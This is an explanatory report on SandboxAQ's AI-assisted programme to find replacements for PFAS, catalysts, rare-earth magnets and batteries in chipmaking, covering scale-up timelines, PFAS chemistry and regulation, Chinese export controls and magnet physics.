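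Results from different laboratories may be hard to compare. Four American laboratories tested the same catalyst and got inconsistent results, according to Stanford University's *Study finds reproducibility is key to AI-driven science* (2026). A team led by the SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory traced the differences to the laboratories' methods and wrote guidelines to reduce them. SandboxAQ plans to use several laboratory partners and learn from their measurements. Unless the partners first agree on equipment and procedure, the models could learn differences between laboratories rather than between catalysts.

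### From a formula to a factory

New materials are usually made in the laboratory in small amounts and are impure by industrial standards. The purest of the Florida group's new compounds made up 97 per cent of its sample, which was enough to prove that it existed. Suppliers of process chemicals to advanced fabs often have to keep metal impurities to a few parts per billion, and 3 per cent is 30 million parts per billion. Magnets and backup batteries don't have to be nearly that pure, but the gas precursors that SandboxAQ's catalysts would help to produce must be. Removing the last traces of a contaminant can require a different process from the one that worked in the laboratory.

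The next step is scaling up from grams to tonnes, and heat and ingredients spread less evenly through a large reactor than through a small one. Wildcat Discovery Technologies' *Wildcat produces 1MT of LFP, secures multiple customer offtake agreements* (2024) reports that the company developed its own recipe for lithium iron phosphate, a battery material, scaled it up and produced a one-tonne pilot batch in just under 24 months. Battery makers and vehicle companies then began their own tests. Manufacturers already understood this compound, so a new one would probably take longer.

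Pilot production is also too small to supply an industry. The Energy Department's Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) has worked for years with ACP Technologies on pitch, a carbon-rich raw material for graphite and carbon fibre. ACP now runs a pilot plant in Kentucky that makes 75 pounds (34 kilograms) an hour, or about 300 tonnes a year if it runs continuously. Its larger commercial plant should open in 2029, about three years after the pilot plant was up and running.

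Toolmakers then have to accept the material, because they specify which fluids and parts can go into their machines. A fab that ignores their specifications risks damaging equipment worth many millions of dollars. For magnets, the toolmaker is the customer and may have to redesign a motor or pump around a weaker or heavier part. Backup batteries mostly skip this stage, but the fab's electrical and fire-safety engineers still have to approve them.

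Fab qualification comes last. For a material that affects the wafer, engineers run test wafers beside normal production and compare the defects and the share of working chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American trade body, has put the average time for a wafer to get through a fab at about 12 weeks. A widely used reliability standard, JESD47, then calls for running finished chips hot for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, which faster simulation does not shorten. One trouble-free pass through the fab and the test takes more than four months. Chipmakers usually want several passes, and each change to the material can mean starting again.

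Cost can stop a material at any of these stages. A laboratory run on a thin film often costs hundreds of dollars, according to Discovered Materials, while a plant costs far more and must be built before the material has any sales. SandboxAQ intends to license its formulas, which leaves that investment to its manufacturing partners. They will compare the new material with one that already works, comes from a factory already paid for, and has years of production data. A secure domestic supply may justify a higher price, but how much higher depends on the buyer.

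### How much of a ten-year programme AI could save

Suppose a conventional programme takes ten years, including three to find a candidate and two for scale-up. The scale-up figure roughly matches Wildcat's experience, and the others are illustrative.

| Stage | Conventional | AI speeds up the search | AI also halves laboratory work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 3 years | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| Making and testing in the laboratory | 2 years | 2 years | 1 year |
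| Scale-up | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| Toolmaker approval and fab qualification | 3 years | 3 years | 3 years |
| **Total** | **10 years** | **7 years** | **6 years** |

Computer scientists call the general rule Amdahl's law. If a stage takes up a fraction f of a programme of length T, and a new method makes that stage s times faster, the new length is:

T × (1 − f + f/s)

In this example, the programme takes ten years (T) and the search takes up 30% of that time (f = 0.3). SandboxAQ's advertised speed-up of 20,000 times would cut the search from three years to a little over an hour, and the programme to seven years. A speed-up of only 100 times would cut the search to 11 days, and the programme would still take about seven years. Almost all of the benefit therefore comes from the first hundredfold speed-up, and even the full 20,000 makes the programme only about 1.4 times faster.

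The time AI saves depends heavily on how long the search would otherwise have taken. SandboxAQ refers to decades of trial and error, which is fair for some materials. If chemists would have needed 20 years to find a candidate and the later stages take seven, AI could cut the programme from 27 years to seven. That requires a good candidate to exist among the materials the software can search. It also requires the model to identify that candidate, which depends on accuracy rather than speed.

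Failures late in the programme could easily cancel out the time AI saves. In this example, if the first candidate fails at the end of scale-up, making, testing and scaling up another adds four years, more than the three that AI saved. A team can protect itself by scaling up two or three candidates at once, but each needs its own pilot production line. Software that predicts which candidates will be impure, disordered or expensive to make could therefore be worth more than software that finds candidates faster.

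Projects under the CHIPS R&D Office's funding notice normally last five years, though nobody has published the length of SandboxAQ's. In the example, an AI-assisted programme that began in June 2026 would have a material one year into toolmaker and fab testing by June 2031, and would finish in mid-2033.

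## Replacing PFAS and improving catalysts in chip factories

PFAS and catalysts are the two of the four programme areas most closely related to chipmaking itself. SandboxAQ has to find replacements for PFAS that match their already very good performance without relying on the chemical bond that makes them work. Neither the company nor the Commerce Department has said which reactions it will try to improve with new catalysts.

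### Why fabs use PFAS

About 10,000 PFAS exist, and industry makes and uses more than 1,400 of them, according to the European Court of Auditors' *Der Ansatz der EU im Bereich PFAS* (2026). They all contain carbon-fluorine bonds, which the European Commission's *PFAS pollution* ranks among the strongest in organic chemistry.

Fluorine pulls electrons towards itself more strongly than any other element. This makes its bond with carbon about 14 kilocalories per mole stronger than a carbon-hydrogen bond, according to *PFAS-Containing Heat Transfer Fluids Used in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2023), by the Semiconductor PFAS Consortium, a group of chipmakers, toolmakers and chemical suppliers. In a fully fluorinated molecule, the carbon-carbon bonds are stronger too, and a layer of fluorine atoms shields them from attack. Such a molecule withstands heat, does not burn and reacts with almost nothing.

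Fluorine also holds its electrons so tightly that neighbouring molecules barely attract one another. The liquids therefore stay runny when cold, and the solids have a low surface energy, so water and oil do not stick to them. The stability that keeps hot acid from breaking these molecules down also makes them last for a very long time in rivers.

### Heat-transfer fluids

Fabs need their best coolants for dry etching, in which a plasma (an electrically charged gas) removes material from parts of the wafer. An electrostatic chuck holds the wafer in place with a voltage, and coolant flows close by to carry away the plasma's heat. A single chamber can need more than 10 kilowatts of cooling, about as much as 15 commercial refrigerators provide. The fab may set the temperature anywhere from −60°C to 120°C, depending on the process, and has to hold it to within a tenth of a degree.

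The coolant must stay liquid somewhat beyond both ends of that range. The consortium asks for a boiling point of at least 135°C and a pour point (the lowest temperature at which a liquid still flows) of −80°C or below. The fluid must also conduct almost no electricity and have a low dielectric constant (a measure of how strongly a material responds to an electric field), or it will disturb the chuck and the plasma.

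| Property | Dry etching needs | Fluorinated fluid | Hydrocarbon oil | Silicone oil | Glycol and water |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boiling point | 135°C or more | 135°C | 181°C | 260°C | 107°C |
| Pour point | −80°C or less | −100°C | −81°C | −100°C | −35°C |
| Dielectric constant | 2 or less | 1.92 | 2.1 | 2.28 | Over 37 |
| Thin enough when cold | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Flash point | None, or above 93°C | None | 58°C | 47°C | 142°C |
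| Contaminates the fab | No | No | Yes | Severely | Yes |

Silicone oil has the widest temperature range, but a few drops normally escape when technicians change a part, and silicone residue can ruin nearly all the chips on a wafer. Mixtures of glycol and water are common in fabs for less demanding jobs. Hydrocarbon oil comes close on several measures. For testing finished chips, where the electrical and viscosity limits are looser, it meets every requirement in the consortium's comparison except the one on flammability. A fab that could house its test equipment safely with a flammable liquid inside might be able to use an oil that is already on sale.

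A new molecule for dry etching is harder to find because the requirements conflict. Chemists usually raise a liquid's boiling point by making its molecules larger, but larger molecules attract each other more, so the liquid thickens or freezes at higher temperatures. Fluorinated liquids largely avoid this because their molecules attract each other weakly. Most other organic liquids also contain a lot of hydrogen, which makes them flammable.

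SandboxAQ may be able to replace PFAS with other fluorinated molecules. The consortium counts a molecule as PFAS only if it contains a −CF₂− or −CF₃ group, in which a carbon atom has two or three fluorines. A molecule with no more than one fluorine on each carbon would fall outside that definition and might keep some of the useful properties of PFAS. It could still be toxic or persistent, though, and the award requires replacements without "environmental toxicity or bioaccumulation risks", according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's notice.

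Fabs could also change the equipment instead of the fluid. Their chillers contain a second fluorinated chemical, the refrigerant. Carbon dioxide could replace it in processes that never go below about −50°C, but it freezes at around −57°C, so it can't cool the coldest ones. Ammonia is another possible replacement, but it is toxic and mildly flammable, and fire codes often require ammonia chillers to stand in a separate building, which makes precise temperature control harder. The consortium therefore recommends research on chillers and tools as well as fluids, and a materials search can address only part of that research.

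### Lubricants, coatings and surface treatments

Lubricants in vacuum pumps and on the robot arms that move wafers must not evaporate into the vacuum, shed particles, or react with the corrosive gases that pass through the pump. Fabs mostly use perfluoropolyethers, oils with a fluorinated chain, often thickened into a grease with the fluorinated plastic PTFE. The best known substitutes for vacuum work are heavy synthetic hydrocarbons developed for spacecraft. They evaporate very slowly, but oxygen and fluorine degrade them. Solid lubricants such as molybdenum disulphide suit some bearings, and magnetic bearings need no lubricant, but replacing a bearing means redesigning the machine.

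Insulating coatings on wires, heaters and other parts have to block a voltage while withstanding heat and, in some places, acid or plasma. Fluorinated plastics such as PTFE do all of this up to about 260°C. Polyimide, the amber film common in electronics, handles similar heat but absorbs moisture and breaks down in strong alkali. Another plastic, PEEK, is tough but dissolves in concentrated sulphuric acid. Ceramics such as alumina resist plasma well but can crack on a part that bends. A fab could probably replace PFAS in many individual coatings, but it would need several materials instead of one.

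Surface treatments stop liquids or other surfaces from sticking, and fluorine helps by lowering surface energy. A surface packed with −CF₃ groups has a surface energy of about 6 millinewtons per metre, compared with 20 or more for the hydrogen equivalent, −CH₃. Hydrocarbon coatings therefore repel water, which has a surface tension of 72 millinewtons per metre, but not most oils and solvents, which have surface tensions of roughly 20 to 30. They are the obvious substitute for fluorinated coatings on parts that only have to shed water.

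### What the official list leaves out

The department's list does not mention lithography, the step that prints the circuit pattern on the wafer. Photoresists, the light-sensitive films used for this, usually contain a photoacid generator, which releases an acid when light hits it. The acid changes how easily the film dissolves. Many generators contain fluorine because it makes the acid very strong, so a little light has a large effect. Photoresists also contain fluorinated surfactants, which help them spread evenly. The consortium devoted a case study to each of these uses.

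Fluorinated gases for plasma etching are missing too. Some of these count as PFAS, and they are especially hard to replace because the etching depends on the fluorine itself. Fluorine combines with silicon to form a gas that the pump removes, while carbon and fluorine together leave a film that protects the walls of a narrow trench. *SEMI Industry Headwinds*, by Amano (2023) of the chip industry association SEMI, also lists filters, tubing, seals, cables and circuit boards among the industry's uses of PFAS.

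A fab could therefore adopt all four of SandboxAQ's replacements and still contain many PFAS. This weakens the company's warning about factories that cannot certify PFAS-free alternatives, because the award as described would not let a fab certify itself PFAS-free. Some lithography chemicals might fit under "surface treatment", and the unpublished contract could cover more than the list. Other companies are working on PFAS uses that the list leaves out. Metal-oxide photoresists, for example, respond to light directly and do not need a photoacid generator.

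### Whether compliant alternatives exist

SandboxAQ's press release, which The Quantum Insider reproduced, says of all four uses that "no compliant alternatives yet exist at scale". The consortium's evidence supports a narrower claim. The consortium found no alternative fluid that meets every requirement for etching or testing, but it chose to study etching because the requirements there are the hardest to meet. Its members also include companies that make or depend on PFAS and would benefit from exemptions. Water and glycol already cool less demanding equipment, and fabs could probably use other materials for some lubricants and coatings.

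The consortium sorts possible replacements by how long they would take to reach high-volume production:

- **An existing substitute that works in existing equipment** would take three to four years.
- **An existing substitute that needs new tools or processes** would take three to more than ten years.
- **A substitute that someone still has to invent** would take five to more than 25 years, with no guarantee of success.

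It warns that some uses may have no substitute. *The Impact of a Potential PFAS Restriction on the Semiconductor Sector* (2023), a report by the engineering consultancy RINA, uses the same categories. SandboxAQ's programme falls mainly in the third. Even if its software found, within a year, a molecule that worked in existing chillers, the three to four years of trials would still follow. If toolmakers had to redesign the chillers, it could take ten years or more.

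RINA credits industry-wide coordination with the success of an earlier voluntary phase-out of PFOS, one of the most notorious PFAS. But the consortium's own case study describes how fabs replaced PFOS and its relative PFOA with shorter-chain PFAS, so they still depended on this class of chemicals.

In December 2022, the American company 3M announced that it would stop making all PFAS by the end of 2025. Its Fluorinert and Novec fluids were among the best known coolants for fabs. 3M's decision strengthens SandboxAQ's case about supply by showing that a fab can lose a chemical that is still legal. But the easiest replacement is another fluorinated fluid, such as Galden, which the Belgian company Syensqo makes in Italy. A fab that switches keeps its equipment running but replaces an American supplier with a foreign one.

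### The rules in late 2026

Whether a material is "compliant" also depends on the rules, and no federal rule appears to ban PFAS in American fabs. The pressure to replace them comes mainly from Europe, where five countries proposed restricting the whole class in 2023.

Two committees of the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) disagree about exemptions from a proposed PFAS ban. The risk committee wants the ban to start 18 months after the law takes effect, with almost no use-specific exemptions except for protective equipment, according to White & Case's *Europe's PFAS restriction proposal is moving forward* (2026). The committee on social and economic effects, SEAC, prefers a broad ban with temporary exemptions of five or 12 years on top of the 18 months. In a June presentation, ECHA (2026) listed electronics and semiconductors among the sectors the committees had evaluated in detail. The original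 proposal had marked chip manufacturing as a candidate for the 12-year exemption.

SEAC adopted its final opinion on 19 November 2026, ending almost five and a half years of formal evaluation, according to Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction*. Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026) reports that the committee backed a restriction and that legislation should follow in early 2027. Member states must then agree to it. Publication is not expected until 2029 or 2030, according to a legal analysis in the National Law Review, which also notes that most exemptions in SEAC's draft lasted 13.5 years. A fab with such an exemption could keep using PFAS until sometime between 2042 and 2044, whereas under the risk committee's approach it would have to stop between 2030 and 2032.

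European law can affect a factory in Arizona through suppliers, including the Dutch lithography company ASML, and through customers who import its chips, even though it doesn't govern what the factory puts in its chillers. Spare parts may become a problem sooner than coolants. The consortium says that fabs often run equipment that is 15 or more years old, but SEAC declined in its March draft to support a proposed 20-year exemption for spare parts as worded. Enforcement is also uneven. The European Court of Auditors found that a third of EU countries carry out no checks on the PFAS restrictions already in their chemicals law.

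Long exemptions would help fabs but reduce demand for substitutes. Environmental groups warn in EEB's *ECHA experts back EU-wide restriction of PFAS "forever chemicals"* (2026) that broad exemptions would penalise companies that have already invested in alternatives. SandboxAQ would be penalised in this way if it found a good coolant in 2028 and its customers did not have to switch to it until the 2040s.

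Federal PFAS policy has been loosening. Besides the delayed deadlines for monitoring drinking water that Nellis reported, the Environmental Protection Agency said in May 2025 that it planned to give water companies until 2031, two years longer than before, to meet its limits for PFOA and PFOS. These rules apply to water suppliers, so the delays do not change what a fab may buy, but they reduce the pressure to trace pollution to its source. At the state level, Minnesota will ban products with intentionally added PFAS from 2032 unless the state decides that a use is currently unavoidable. Maine has a similar law but exempts semiconductors and the materials used to make them.

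The risk of production cuts that SandboxAQ describes is therefore real but not imminent. For an American fab, it currently comes more from suppliers leaving the market than from regulators.

### SandboxAQ's study of breaking down PFAS

SandboxAQ hopes to destroy PFAS on site where fabs cannot replace them. Its published evidence is a computational study, *Breaking down per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances (PFAS)* (Rask, Huntington and colleagues, *Chemical Science*, 2025). Most of the study's authors worked at SandboxAQ, and others came from Accenture, Amazon Web Services and the University of Michigan.

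The researchers studied three acids of increasing length: trifluoroacetic acid (TFA), with two carbon atoms, perfluorobutanoic acid (PFBA), with four, and PFOA, with eight. Some fluorinated coolants turn into TFA when they break down in the air. For each acid, the researchers calculated the energy needed to pull one fluorine atom away from its carbon.

DFT, the method behind most of SandboxAQ's training data, handles this task poorly. When a bond breaks, its two electrons separate, one going to each fragment, but DFT tends to leave both electrons spread over the two fragments. An exact calculation would consider every way of distributing the electrons among the available orbitals, but for PFOA, with 150 electrons and 330 orbitals, there are about 10¹⁵¹ ways.

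Rask and colleagues used a method called incremental full configuration interaction, which splits the problem into small pieces. It calculates the correlation energy (the part that comes from electrons avoiding one another) for one orbital at a time, then adds corrections for pairs, triples and groups of four:

E = Σ ε_i + Σ ε_ij + Σ ε_ijk + Σ ε_ijkl

Each correction contains only what the smaller groups missed. For a pair of orbitals, for example, it is the energy of the two together minus their separate contributions:

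ε_ij = E(ij) − ε_i − ε_j

The corrections shrink as the groups get larger, so the researchers stopped at groups of four. Because the pieces are independent, the team could spread them over a million virtual processors in Amazon's cloud and finish the PFOA calculation within a day.

TFA's bond was the strongest of the three. All four versions of DFT the team tested overestimated the bond energies, by 9.3 to 18.2 kilocalories per mole for PFOA. If the bond energy were the only barrier to breaking the bond, an overestimate of 10.6 kilocalories per mole at 0°C would make DFT's predicted half-life about 300 million times too long.

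The size of the gap is uncertain. Nobody has measured these bonds, although the results fall in the usual range for similar molecules. The researchers described the electrons with a fairly small set of mathematical functions, which tends to make bond energies too low in calculations like theirs and affects DFT less, so part of the gap may come from that choice. The last correction, for groups of four, still changed PFOA's result by 2.8 kilocalories, enough to alter the predicted rate about 170-fold.

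A fast model trained on DFT would reproduce these errors. Rask and colleagues suggest using their more accurate results as training data, though these cover only three molecules. This could give the company a real advantage if it can afford to produce enough results like these.

#### From the calculation to a treatment unit

The study is much more preliminary than Accenture, a partner in the project, suggested when it wrote that "a promising solution is starting to take shape". The researchers stretched one bond in an isolated molecule and held the rest rigid. In water, however, PFOA loses a hydrogen ion and becomes negatively charged, and treatment usually attacks it with added electrons, a catalyst or extreme heat. The paper lists surfaces, surrounding liquid and reaction paths as possible next steps, but does not propose a catalyst or a reactor.

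Others have taken some of those steps. A University of California team simulated PFAS breaking apart on an electrically charged metal surface (San Diego Supercomputer Center, 2026). Chemists have also destroyed PFAS in the laboratory by milling them with phosphate salts and recovered the fluorine for reuse.

A fab's wastewater is difficult to treat because the PFAS in it are dilute. Cornell University researchers tested the discharge from three American fabs and found between 376 and 623 nanograms per litre of the PFAS they were looking for. A fab that discharged 10 million litres a day at 500 nanograms per litre would have to process all that water to destroy five grams of PFAS.

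An engineer would first capture the PFAS on a filter or resin, then destroy them in a small volume and remove the fluoride released. The treatment unit would also have to avoid breaking long molecules into short ones such as TFA, which are harder to capture. Checking that it works would be difficult because, according to DQIndia's *Consortium publishes survey results of PFAS discharges to wastewater*, the industry still needs better methods for identifying and measuring PFAS at low concentrations. SandboxAQ has not published a test of any such unit.

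### Catalysts for precursor gases

The first job for catalysts under the award is to help make precursor gases. In atomic layer deposition, which builds up a film from these gases, a machine lets in one gas, which sticks to the wafer in a single layer. The machine then clears out the excess and lets in a second gas that reacts with that layer, and it repeats these steps until the film is thick enough. An impurity in either gas can end up in the chip.

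Silicon precursors show what a catalyst does here. Manufacturers start with trichlorosilane, a liquid they make from silicon and hydrogen chloride, and exchange its chlorine and hydrogen atoms between molecules:

2 SiHCl₃ ⇌ SiH₂Cl₂ + SiCl₄

The first product, dichlorosilane, can supply the silicon for insulating films of silicon nitride. If the exchange continues, it produces silane (SiH₄), another common precursor. Resin beads with nitrogen-based amine groups speed up the reaction, and distillation separates the products.

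Boron compounds and other impurities can block the amine groups in such a catalyst by binding to them, and too much heat breaks the groups off the resin. The catalyst can also shed traces of itself into the gas while still working, which may be worse for a chipmaker than a slow reaction. A search should therefore put cleanliness and lifetime ahead of speed. SandboxAQ built AQCat for crystal surfaces, so it would be more useful for metal catalysts than for a soft resin like this one.

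### Catalysts for exhaust gases

The second job is to destroy fluorinated gases after etching and chamber cleaning. Carbon tetrafluoride is one of the most stubborn. It lasts for about 50,000 years in the atmosphere and, over a century, warms the planet roughly 7,400 times as much as the same mass of carbon dioxide. Steam can break it down:

CF₄ + 2 H₂O → CO₂ + 4 HF

Without a catalyst, this needs temperatures well above 1,000°C. Catalysts based on alumina (aluminium oxide) can do it at about 700 to 750°C, which saves fuel or electricity. A scrubber then removes the hydrogen fluoride (HF), a highly corrosive gas.

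The hydrogen fluoride is also what wears out the catalyst, because it turns alumina into aluminium fluoride:

Al₂O₃ + 6 HF → 2 AlF₃ + 3 H₂O

Extra steam slows this reaction. Long exposure to heat also merges the catalyst's fine pores, leaving less surface for the gas to react on, and exhaust from silicon etching can clog the bed with silica dust. SandboxAQ could help by finding a material that lasts longer or works at a lower temperature. Errors in its energy predictions would matter less here than at room temperature, since at about 730°C an error of 0.1 eV in the energy barrier changes the predicted rate only about threefold. But a catalyst's lifetime depends on months of slow chemical damage, which a calculation of how one molecule sticks to a clean surface does not capture.

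This programme could also help with fluorinated etching gases, which the PFAS list omits. A better exhaust catalyst could keep more of these gases out of the air, though it would not replace them. Many fabs already destroy them without a catalyst, using burners or plasma.

### The evidence of foreign control

The department cites no country, supplier or market share in its notice to support its claim of foreign control over catalysts, though it does give China's share of magnet production. SandboxAQ's announcement also includes no figures on catalysts.

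Foreign companies are important in both markets. Japan's Hitachi developed a catalytic system for fluorinated exhaust, and South Korea's EcoPro HN sells catalysts for the same purpose. Edwards, a large supplier of burners and plasma systems, is based in Britain and has a Swedish owner. Precursor suppliers include France's Air Liquide, the American company Entegris, and EMD Electronics, the American arm of Germany's Merck. Most of these companies come from allied countries, and none of this shows that one supplier could stop American production.

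Allies can restrict supplies too. In July 2019, during a political dispute, Japan tightened controls on exports of hydrogen fluoride, photoresists and fluorinated polyimide to South Korea, whose chipmakers depended on them. The department could reasonably want a domestic alternative even to a friendly supplier. But to show that catalysts deserve priority, it would need to identify the formulations that American companies cannot make or buy elsewhere, and find out where the precursor plants are. If a gas is made in Asia, the fab would still depend on shipments from there even if an American company owned the catalyst recipe.

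## Replacing rare-earth magnets and lithium batteries

NIST states that China makes more than 90 per cent of neodymium magnets. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC is seeking chipmaking equipment that doesn't contain Chinese rare-earth magnets* supports this, putting China's share of finished permanent magnets at 95 per cent.

Both figures are shares of a world market that mostly serves cars, appliances and wind turbines. Nobody appears to have published China's share of the magnets in chipmaking machines. It could be lower, because Japanese companies also make high-grade magnets, and a company that sells chipmaking machines for millions of dollars can afford to pay extra for them. The Japanese companies still buy some of their raw materials from China.

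### Where chipmaking machines use magnets

The most demanding use is in lithography, where a moving stage has to place the wafer under the lens to within a few nanometres. Taiwanese industry sources cited by TrendForce say this precision depends on rare-earth magnets in brushless motors and magnetic levitation systems. A brushless motor has no sliding contacts to wear down and shed dust, and levitation removes friction.

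Magnets also turn the motors of vacuum pumps and wafer-handling robots. In sputtering, which coats a wafer with metal, magnets behind a metal plate trap electrons close to the plate's surface. The electrons make the plasma there denser, and the plasma knocks metal atoms off the plate and onto the wafer.

A replacement magnet doesn't have to suit all of these machines. Extra weight on a lithography stage slows every movement, but a conveyor between machines can use a bulkier motor.

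### Chinese export controls in late 2026

Only one of China's two sets of export controls is in force. Since April 2025, it has required exporters to get a licence for each shipment of seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Neodymium is not one of the seven, but neodymium magnets that have to work at high temperatures also need a licence because they contain a little dysprosium or terbium.

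The second set, from October 2025, added five more elements and applied to products made abroad with Chinese rare earths. *China's New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains* (Baskaran, 2025) warned that it covered goods with even trace Chinese content and increased the risk to chip supply chains. After a summit between Presidents Xi and Trump, China suspended these rules for a year. On 9 November 2026, it extended the suspension, but only until 10 January 2027 (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026).

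SandboxAQ's press release refers to "neodymium and other heavy rare earth elements", but neodymium is a light one. The difference matters because China's current licensing rules don't cover neodymium magnets made without the heavy rare earths dysprosium and terbium, though China could extend the rules to neodymium at any time.

The controls have worried chip companies. In October 2026, three people familiar with the matter told Reuters that TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, was looking for alternatives to rare-earth parts in its factory equipment (Smith (2026), *TSMC seeks factory-equipment alternatives to thwart China's rare earths grip, sources say*). It had asked suppliers about motors without rare earths for factory automation, an easier application than lithography. Two of the sources said the talks were early and had not led to large-scale adoption (Newtalk (2026), *路透：台積電探尋稀土零組件替代方案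 防中國管制衝擊*).

There is less evidence of actual harm. When China announced the October 2025 rules, the industry feared delays to the most advanced lithography machines, but no public report appears to document a chipmaking machine that shipped late for lack of magnets. Taiwan's economy ministry said at the time that Europe, the United States and Japan supplied most of the island's rare-earth materials (Reuters' *Taiwan says doesn’t need China for most of its rare earths needs* (2025)). TSMC also had one to two years of rare-earth supplies, according to Tom's Hardware. However, a chipmaker's stock of materials such as polishing powder would not help a toolmaker that had run out of magnets.

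The best documented case involves a different product, the precision parts and coatings made by Sindlhauser Materials, a small German company in the supply chain of the lithography company ASML. Sindlhauser gets almost all its rare earths from China, which put it on an export-control list in July 2026 in response to European sanctions over Russia. 观察者网's *欧盟找上中方：放过这家德企吧，毕竟是阿斯麦供应商* (2026) recounts that people familiar with the case told Bloomberg the company could close within months. The case supports the department's general worry, since it involved one obscure supplier and a dispute unrelated to chips.

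### What makes a magnet strong

Four properties determine whether a material can replace neodymium-iron-boron, the compound in neodymium magnets.

- **Magnetisation** is the combined strength of a material's atomic magnets per unit of volume. Engineers often multiply it by the magnetic constant μ₀ and call the result polarisation, J, which they measure in teslas (T). Polarisation reaches its highest value, saturation, when all the atomic magnets line up.
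- **Anisotropy** is the energy it takes to turn the magnetisation away from the crystal's preferred direction. Without it, a magnet would not hold its direction.
- **Coercivity** is the opposing magnetic field that brings the magnetisation down to zero.
- **Energy product** measures how much useful field a magnet can supply for its size. A magnet with twice the energy product can fill the same gap in a motor with the same field at half the volume.

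Saturation polarisation sets an upper limit on the energy product. Suppose a magnet keeps its full polarisation J while a field H opposes it. The magnetic flux density inside is B = J − μ₀H, so the product of B and H is:

BH = JH − μ₀H²

This is largest when H = J/(2μ₀), which gives:

(BH)max = J²/(4μ₀)

Neodymium-iron-boron has a saturation polarisation of about 1.6 T, which limits its energy product to 1.6² ÷ (4 × 1.257 × 10⁻⁶), or about 509,000 J/m³ (509 kJ/m³). The best commercial magnets reach a little over 400 kJ/m³.

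To approach the limit, a magnet must also keep its polarisation while the opposing field is half as large as J, or 0.8 T here. That takes anisotropy. Physicists combine the two requirements in a hardness number, where K is the anisotropy energy per unit of volume:

κ = √(μ₀K)/J

As a rule of thumb, a material can be made into a good magnet of any shape only if its κ is above 1. The table gives rounded values at room temperature. Measured values for iron nitride and iron-nickel vary considerably between studies.

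| Material | J (T) | Limit on energy product (kJ/m³) | K (MJ/m³) | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neodymium-iron-boron | 1.6 | 509 | 4.9 | 1.55 |
| Ferrite | 0.48 | 46 | 0.35 | 1.4 |
| Manganese-bismuth | 0.8 | 127 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Iron-nickel (ordered) | 1.6 | 509 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Iron nitride | 2.4 | 1,146 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Ferrite and manganese-bismuth resist demagnetisation well enough but are too weakly magnetised, while iron-nickel and iron nitride have the opposite problem. Neodymium-iron-boron avoids this trade-off because iron supplies most of its magnetisation and neodymium most of its anisotropy. To match its polarisation with a hardness parameter (κ) of at least 1, a new compound would need an anisotropy constant (K) of about 2 MJ/m³. Iron-platinum easily exceeds that, but platinum costs far too much for most motors.

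### The alternatives to neodymium magnets

Ferrite, an iron oxide with strontium or barium, is the material in most refrigerator magnets. It is cheap and already on sale. EconoTimes' *TSMC Discusses Fab Motors That Avoid China-Sourced Rare Earths* (2026) notes that some permanent-magnet motors can use it. But the best ferrites have an energy product of only about 40 kJ/m³. To supply the same field as a 400 kJ/m³ neodymium magnet, a ferrite magnet needs ten times the volume and, because it is less dense, nearly seven times the mass. The extra size and weight may be acceptable in a conveyor or pump, but probably not on a lithography stage.

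Iron nitride has the highest limit in the table and uses only iron and nitrogen. The American company Niron Magnetics already produces magnets from it, according to TrendForce's *From Rare Earth-Free Magnets to New Supply Chains*. However, its coercivity is low, typically around 0.3 T in laboratory-made powders. An isolated magnet with that coercivity and a polarisation of 2.4 T would have to be nearly three times as long as it is wide, or its own field would demagnetise it. Many motors use flat magnets and would therefore need redesigning.

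Iron nitride also breaks down at a little over 200°C. Manufacturers make most neodymium magnets by pressing powder and then sintering it (fusing it by heating) at around 1,000°C. SandboxAQ wants formulas that suit existing American production equipment, which would rule out any compound that breaks down at sintering temperatures.

Manganese-bismuth has the unusual advantage that its coercivity increases as it warms. An energy product of even 80 kJ/m³ would be twice ferrite's and enough for many pumps and robots. But China refines about four fifths of the world's bismuth and has required export licences for it since February 2025, and the United States mines almost no manganese. So a manganese-bismuth magnet would fail NIST's requirement for domestic elements, even though it would contain no rare earths.

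Iron-nickel is the most appealing substitute for rare-earth magnets because both metals are common. Its magnetic form, tetrataenite, has alternating layers of iron and nickel atoms and is found in meteorites that cooled over millions of years. The layers form only below about 320°C, where the atoms hardly move. Laboratories have made small quantities, but no one sells it as a bulk magnet. A computer can easily identify iron-nickel as promising, but finding a way to make it in hours is hard.

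#### The claims for MagNex

The closest precedent for SandboxAQ's magnet programme is MagNex, which the British company Materials Nexus announced in June 2024 as a rare-earth-free magnet designed with AI. The company said it had used its software to analyse more than 100 million compositions, and had designed, made and tested the magnet within three months, 200 times faster than usual. It also said the materials would cost a fifth as much as those in a rare-earth magnet and cut carbon emissions by 70 per cent.

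If three months is 200 times faster than usual, the usual time is 50 years, which is a generous baseline. Teams in Japan and the United States separately developed neodymium-iron-boron magnets in the early 1980s, and companies were selling them within a few years. Materials Nexus does not appear to have published MagNex's composition, coercivity or energy product. Without this information, engineers cannot tell whether MagNex competes with neodymium magnets or with ferrite, which also contains no rare earths and is already very cheap.

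### Why a good crystal can still make a poor magnet

Anisotropy is a property of the crystal, but coercivity depends heavily on how a manufacturer turns that crystal into a solid block. A perfect grain of neodymium-iron-boron should resist an opposing field of about 7.7 T, yet ordinary magnets demagnetize at 1 or 2 T. Their magnetization starts to reverse at a weak spot, often a damaged grain surface, and the reversal spreads from there. Manufacturers try to keep the grains small and well aligned, and to surround each one with a thin neodymium-rich layer that stops reversal from spreading to the next.

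A common formula describes the loss:

μ₀H_c = αμ₀H_a − NJ

H_c is the coercivity and H_a is the anisotropy field, the opposing field that a perfect grain would withstand. The factor α, which is below 1, represents defects and poor alignment, and N represents the stray fields from neighbouring grains. With α at 0.35 and N at 1, the formula gives neodymium-iron-boron a coercivity of 0.35 × 7.7 − 1.6, or about 1.1 T, which is realistic. Iron-nickel has an anisotropy field of only about 1.6 T. The same grain structure would give it a coercivity of 0.35 × 1.6 − 1.6, which is below zero, so it would not work as a permanent magnet.

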